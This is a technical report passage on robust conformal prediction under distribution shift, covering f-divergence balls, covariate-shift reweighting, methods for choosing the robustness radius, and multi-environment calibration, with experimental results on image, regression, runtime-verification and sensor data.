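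Like the guarantee of Cauchois and colleagues, the basic guarantee for Lévy-Prokhorov balls averages over calibration samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds a version that holds with high probability for the user's particular calibration sample. In its tests on artificially corrupted photographs, this version gave usable sets under mild and moderate corruption. Every method got worse as the corruption grew, and any fixed radius eventually became too small.

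### Separating changes in inputs from changes in answers

An f-divergence ball does not distinguish a change in the distribution of inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and answers. The two need different treatment because only the first can be observed from unlabelled inputs alone.

If only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift), a sharper method from Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas (2019) applies. It weights each calibration score by w(x), the likelihood ratio of new inputs to old ones. If half of the calibration patients are over 60 but 80 percent of the new patients are, older patients get a weight of 1.6 and younger ones 0.4. The method sets the threshold so that the scores up to it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the new input's own weight, which is placed at infinity because its score is unknown. The method then achieves coverage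 of at least 1 − α without guarding against a worst case, so the sets are no larger than the actual shift requires. They can shrink if easy inputs become more common.

Reweighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives how much coverage then varies between calibration samples. When errors are equally common at all weights, the variance is the usual α(1 − α)/n multiplied by the average squared weight. If the new inputs come from a third of the old population, the average squared weight is 3, so 1,000 calibration examples give about the same variance as 333 unweighted ones. The variance is larger if errors are more common where the weights are high.

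Cauchois and colleagues object that reweighting requires the likelihood ratio, which is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. They also argue that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unrecorded factors influence the answer. A hospital with older patients may also have different equipment and treatments, and no weighting of the recorded features will correct for those differences.

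Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, combine the two methods. They reweight the calibration scores for the change in inputs, then take the weighted quantile at level g⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α. The radius ρ limits only the change in the distribution of answers at each input. The inputs may shift by any amount, as long as the new ones were possible before. Setting ρ = 0 gives the method of Tibshirani and his co-authors, and setting equal weights essentially gives that of Cauchois and colleagues.

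The weights usually have to be estimated from data. Ai and Ren train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its estimated probabilities into likelihood ratios. Errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by up to half the slope of g times the average error. For ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, an average error of 0.1 in weights that average 1 can reduce it by about 6 percentage points, which is more than the widening adds. A second version of the method also estimates the distribution of scores at each input. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so the loss is small if either estimate is good, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

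Ai and Ren compared the methods in a simulation with 50 features, 1,000 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90 percent. Both the inputs and the answers shifted. Standard conformal prediction and reweighting alone fell short of the target. Using a ball around the joint distribution gave too much coverage and often produced infinite intervals. Ai and Ren's two methods had almost exactly 90 percent coverage when ρ matched the true change in answers.

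Two features of this comparison favour their methods. First, the change in answers was almost exactly the worst one possible in a KL ball of radius 0.01, so a method that protects against every shift in that ball will have coverage only slightly above the target. Second, the joint ball also used the KL divergence. For the largest shift in inputs, its radius was about 0.65, which requires the 99.994 percent quantile and more than 17,000 calibration examples. A chi-squared ball just large enough to contain the same shift requires the 99.7 percent quantile, which is finite with 1,000 examples. That is still very conservative for a change in inputs that the user can observe, so there is still a case for separating the two kinds of shift.

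Another option is to protect against a chosen class of changes in the inputs. The weighted guarantees of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès do this, because coverage that holds under a weighting of the inputs also holds when new data follow that weighting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the user must know precisely which types of shift to expect, and reports that in its experiments the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary. An f-divergence ball requires less knowledge, since the user chooses only its radius, but the guarantee depends on choosing that radius well.

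## Choosing the amount of shift and testing the result

Calibration data cannot determine the radius ρ because they come from the old distribution, and the future distribution could be identical or completely different. Cauchois and colleagues therefore assume that future data may look like the worst large subset of present data. A data set already contains different kinds of input, and new data may concentrate on one of them. If the prediction sets reach the target coverage in each of several subpopulations, they also reach it in any new mixture of those subpopulations. Cauchois and colleagues consider this approach well motivated but heuristic.

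The slices are regions of the input space that contain at least a fraction δ of the data, usually the slabs used for worst-slab coverage. Restricting the data to a slab changes which inputs occur, but not how answers depend on inputs. The paper gives two procedures that find a threshold high enough for these slices, then convert it into a radius.

### Sampling many directions

Algorithm 1 looks for bad slices in many random directions.

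1. Draw k directions at random, for instance uniformly.
2. For each direction, find the lowest threshold at which every slab with at least a share δ of the calibration data has coverage of at least 1 − α.
3. Take the lowest threshold that is high enough for a share 1 − α_v of the directions. With k = 1,000 and α_v = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest of the thresholds from step 2.
4. Convert this threshold into a radius, the largest ρ whose worst-case quantile does not exceed it.

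The user makes three main choices.

| Choice | Meaning | Cost of a stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Smallest slice to protect | A smaller δ gives larger sets and a noisier estimate, because a slab may hold only δn examples |
| α_v | Share of directions in which coverage may fall short | A smaller α_v gives larger sets, and at zero the worst sampled direction sets the threshold |
| k | Number of directions | Computing time grows in proportion to k |

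The user can also favour certain directions. If the data include dates, for example, time is an obvious direction in which to expect a shift.

The threshold always lies between the 1 − α and 1 − αδ quantiles of the calibration scores. The lower limit holds because the largest slab contains all the data, and the upper limit holds because the 1 − αδ quantile already gives coverage of at least 1 − α on every slab with a share δ of the data. For α = 0.1 and δ = ⅓, the upper limit is the 96.7 percent quantile, which corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.069, whereas restricting the inputs to a third of the population is a shift of divergence 1. The estimated ρ is therefore the radius of the ball that requires the same threshold, not the size of the shifts the user wants to guard against.

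The choice of f does not affect the sets either. When no two scores tie, each threshold corresponds to one radius for any given f, and converting that radius back to a threshold gives the same prediction sets. In the example, the 96.7 percent quantile corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.069 or a KL radius of 0.046, and both describe the same protection. The choice of f does matter when ρ is fixed in advance.

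Theorem 2 of *Robust Validation* shows that the threshold works nearly as intended on the whole population, not just on the calibration sample. It assumes independent draws from one distribution and a family of slices with finite VC dimension V, which for slabs is proportional to the number of features. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), coverage is at least 1 − α − ε₁ in every slab of share at least δ + ε₂, for a share of at least 1 − α_v − ε₃ of the directions, where

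ε₁ = c√((V log n + t)/(δn)), ε₂ = c√((V log n + t)/n), ε₃ = c√((1 + t)/k)

and c is a constant whose value the paper does not give. With 1,000 directions and 95 percent certainty (t = 3), ε₃ is 0.063c, so the error could exceed an α_v of 0.05. With V = 10, n = 5,000 and δ = ⅓, ε₁ is about 0.23c. Like the bound for worst-slab coverage, the theorem is no certificate at these sample sizes. If the scores have a continuous distribution, it also limits overcoverage, because in a share of roughly α_v of the directions the worst coverage is at most slightly above 1 − α.

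### Estimating one bad direction

Algorithm 2 replaces the random directions with a single estimated one. It splits the calibration data in two and uses one part to fit a linear regression of the nonconformity score on the input features. The fitted coefficients give the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest. The algorithm then uses the other part to find the lowest threshold that reaches the target coverage on every large enough slice in that direction. A variant replaces the regression with a classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

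The regression takes time proportional to nd·min{n, d} for d features, compared with knd for sampling, so it is usually cheaper when k is larger than d. The price is a smaller sample for setting the threshold and a much stronger assumption about the data. Theorem 3 proves that coverage reaches at least 1 − α in every half-space of share δ as the sample grows, under three conditions:

- A single direction is the worst one at every threshold. The scores must tend to rise as the inputs move along it, and no other half-space of at least the same share may have higher scores.
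- The score function and the estimated direction both converge to their true values.
- The scores and the projections of the inputs have continuous distributions.

The assumptions hold, for example, in a regression with normally distributed inputs and noise that grows in one direction, and least squares then finds that direction. Least squares can fail if a model is worst for both the youngest and the oldest patients, because a straight line fitted to those scores may have no slope. Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, but they recommend both algorithms even where the assumptions fail, because looking for uneven coverage within a data set is still useful.

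### Tests on artificial and reweighted data

In the first of the 2020 experiments, the answer was a linear function of ten normally distributed features plus noise. The researchers scored answers by the squared error of a linear model, and varied the model from exactly right to completely wrong by rotating its coefficients away from the true ones. They then moved the test inputs by two standard deviations along one feature. They aimed for 95 percent coverage, using 5,000 calibration examples, 5,000 test examples and 20 repetitions. Algorithm 1 set the threshold with k = 5,000, α_v = 0.05 and δ = ⅓.

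When the model was correct, its errors were pure noise, so shifting the inputs did not change the scores. Both the standard and robust sets had the required coverage, and the robust sets were only slightly larger. As the model got worse, the standard sets' coverage fell substantially, while the robust sets maintained theirs over a fairly wide range of model errors.

The shift in the inputs has a chi-squared divergence of about 27, but with these settings Algorithm 1 cannot return a radius above 0.034. The robust sets can therefore work here only if the scores move far less than the inputs. If the true coefficients point along the feature that moved and the model is completely wrong, standard sets would cover 79 percent of the new answers, and the widest sets that Algorithm 1 could return would cover only 89 percent.

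The next experiment used nine regression data sets from the public UCI repository. In each of 50 repetitions, the researchers split the data into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and fitted a random forest. They then reweighted the test examples to favour one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Standard confidence sets often fell short of their 95 percent coverage target, sometimes badly, even when the reweighting was mild.

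For the robust sets, the researchers fixed ρ at 0.01, roughly the median chi-squared divergence across all the data sets and strengths of reweighting. This raises the quantile from 95 to 97.3 percent. The experiment tests the ball of radius ρ but not the procedures for choosing ρ, since a user would not have the shifted data needed to compute the median.

Average coverage was consistently above the target on five data sets where standard sets had failed to achieve this.

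| Data set | Reported chi-squared divergence | Coverage guaranteed by ρ = 0.01, apart from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 93% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 92% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 53% |

The paper describes all five divergences as roughly in the expected range, which is hard to accept for airfoil, where the divergence is 365 times the chosen radius. Either the figure is a mistake or the scores moved much less than the inputs. According to the paper, the other four data sets had larger shifts. The method did not restore coverage on all of them, though coverage on ailerons was still adequate.

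### Tests on newly collected images

Reweighting produces shifts that the researchers design themselves. To test natural shifts, Cauchois and colleagues used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar had built these sets by following the original procedures, and found in 2019 that the accuracy of published models fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 images and by more than 11 percent on the new ImageNet images. Cauchois and colleagues also used QMNIST, an extended version of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

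They trained a network on 70 percent of each original collection, calibrated on the other 30 percent, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The score was the negative log-probability of the label. They set the threshold with Algorithm 1 and with both versions of Algorithm 2, using half-spaces instead of slabs.

| New test set | Images | Target coverage | Average coverage of standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
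| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 95% | 88% |
| QMNIST | 50,000 | 95% | below target |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 90% | 80% |

All three robust methods had higher coverage than the standard one, and the paper reports that their sets were not substantially larger. It plots the robust sets' coverage and size but does not state the values in the text.

The authors find it notable that the three methods had similar coverage, since the new images probably did not differ from the old ones in the way the methods assume. However, some agreement is expected because every method must choose a threshold between the 1 − α and 1 − αδ quantiles. Wider confidence sets help against many shifts, even if the procedure has not identified the right one.

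The standard sets' failures also show how large the radius had to be for a guarantee. For the error rate to rise from 5 to 12 percent, as on CIFAR-10, the chi-squared divergence between the old and new scores must be at least 0.052. With a 95 percent target and δ = ⅓, neither algorithm can return a radius above 0.034. A radius of 0.052 requires δ to be about 0.26 or less, and a user without labels for the new images would not have known that δ had to be that small.

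### Shifts that the slices miss

Every slice keeps the old relation between inputs and answers. If a disease becomes more severe and the same symptoms now lead to worse outcomes, there may be no slice of the old patients that resembles the new ones. The ball around the old distribution includes some changes of this kind, but the procedure sets its radius using only changes in the inputs. The same problem arises with kinds of input missing from the calibration data, and with hard groups too small or scattered to dominate any slice.

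The choice of features matters just as much. Directions in raw pixel values may mostly reflect brightness or background and have little to do with how hard an image is to classify. Every large slab then has nearly average coverage, and the procedure returns a radius near zero. The user could mistake this for evidence that the model is robust. In high dimensions, random directions can also miss the one with the worst coverage, even when the features are informative.

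Chance has the opposite effect. If a slab contains a third of 5,000 examples, or about 1,667, and true coverage is 95 percent, its measured coverage has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The search picks the slab with the lowest measured coverage, so it raises the threshold somewhat even when true coverage is the same in every slab. This is why the robust sets in the artificial experiment were slightly too large when the model was exactly right.

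Cauchois and colleagues say the most glaring open question is how to choose the right level of robustness. They suggest comparing projections of new, unlabelled inputs with the calibration data, which would at least use some information about the actual shift.

### How later users set the radius

Engineers who adopted the robust threshold have mostly estimated the radius from shifted data or treated it as a safety margin. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) predict whether a running machine will meet a formal specification, such as staying above a minimum height. They calibrate on simulated runs and allow for a difference between the simulated and deployed systems, measured by total variation distance.

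In one test, a simulated robot arm moved a box whose starting position had shifted by a centimetre along each of two axes. The researchers computed scores for 800 runs from each distribution, fitted smooth density curves to both sets and measured the distance between the curves. This gave a radius of 0.051 for their direct method and 0.076 for two methods that also identify which part of the specification is at risk. For a simulated aircraft, the radius was 0.142. With an allowed failure rate of 20 percent, that raises the threshold from the 80 percent quantile to the 94.2 percent quantile. In the aircraft test, the direct method reached 80 percent coverage only with the robust threshold.

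The researchers made these estimates to validate the method. They say that in practice the radius is a tuning parameter, as in robust control engineering. A user with 800 complete runs from the deployed system could calibrate on them directly and would not need a radius.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to simulated drone swarms and again estimates the radius from shifted runs. Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 gave radii between 0.077 and 0.172, depending on the task and the number of drones. With a radius of 0.217 and a coverage target of 70 percent, the direct method's coverage was 69, 78 and 87 percent for three prediction models. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so chance could easily explain the shortfall at 69 percent. The methods that also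 locate the likely failure had 100 percent coverage with all three models, far above the target.

Rahaman and colleagues write that the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. For their vehicle planner, they propose estimating the distance from a few runs under the new conditions or deriving an upper bound from the measured error of their generative model. If they have no data for a condition, such as a new traffic density, they pool data from the most similar conditions. An estimate from a few runs or from similar conditions can be too small, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

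They tested the planner in ten simulated environments, including five that were not in the generative model's training data. When they used a form of the Wasserstein distance instead of an f-divergence, both ways of setting the radius met the 90 percent target and almost eliminated collisions. Without the robust margin, the planner had more safety violations when it could not correct its course along the way.

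### Learning from several environments

If the data come from several hospitals, cameras or instruments, the differences between them show directly how much a new one might differ. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, use these differences to set the threshold without an f-divergence or a radius. The user chooses α, the error rate allowed within an environment, and η, the allowed probability that a new environment exceeds that rate. The paper writes η as δ, but this report already uses δ for the size of a slice.

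The split version of the method has four steps.

1. Train the model on some of the environments and keep m others for calibration.
2. In each calibration environment, find the usual split conformal threshold for coverage of 1 − α.
3. Sort the m thresholds and take the ⌈(m+1)(1−η)⌉-th smallest.
4. Use this threshold in the new environment.

With probability at least 1 − η, the resulting sets contain the true answer for at least a fraction 1 − α of the examples observed in the new environment. The proof uses the rank argument again, but ranks whole environments instead of single examples. It requires the environments to be exchangeable, but allows examples within one environment to depend on each other. The guarantee doesn't cover a hospital unlike any that could have been in the original sample. Duchi and colleagues also show that guaranteeing coverage for each particular environment is essentially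 impossible without further assumptions.

A second version, the jackknife-minmax, uses every environment for both training and calibration. For each environment, it trains a model on all the others and measures that model's errors on the one left out. The prediction interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the models' predictions, extended by the threshold at both ends. This method makes better use of a small number of environments, but it requires more computation, and the gap between the lowest and highest predictions widens the intervals.

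The researchers tested both versions on data from 15 electrodes that measured dopamine, with about 20,000 observations per electrode. They trained and calibrated on five electrodes, tested on the other ten, and repeated this 100 times. Both versions met the coverage guarantee, and the jackknife gave narrower intervals. The researchers also used photographs from 219 wildlife cameras, with 50 cameras for training and calibration and 169 for testing. The split version gave smaller sets on these photographs.

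The method can be very conservative when there are few environments. In the electrode experiment, values of η below 0.33 produced an interval from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, the whole possible range. This can happen because, if the split leaves two environments for calibration, the rank rule gives no finite threshold for η below ⅓, however many observations each environment has. For η = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration environments to give a finite threshold. Even with enough environments, a single unusual one can set the threshold for all the others when η is small.

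A few labelled examples from the new environment can reduce this problem. The researchers divide the scores in each environment by a high quantile of the scores in a small sample from that environment, find the threshold for the rescaled scores, and multiply that threshold by the new environment's quantile. An easy environment then gets smaller sets, and the guarantee still holds for its remaining examples. With 30 labelled examples per electrode or 20 per camera, the quantile they chose is the largest score in the sample. Rescaling reduced average set size in both experiments, though it helped little with the electrodes when the target coverage was close to 100 percent.
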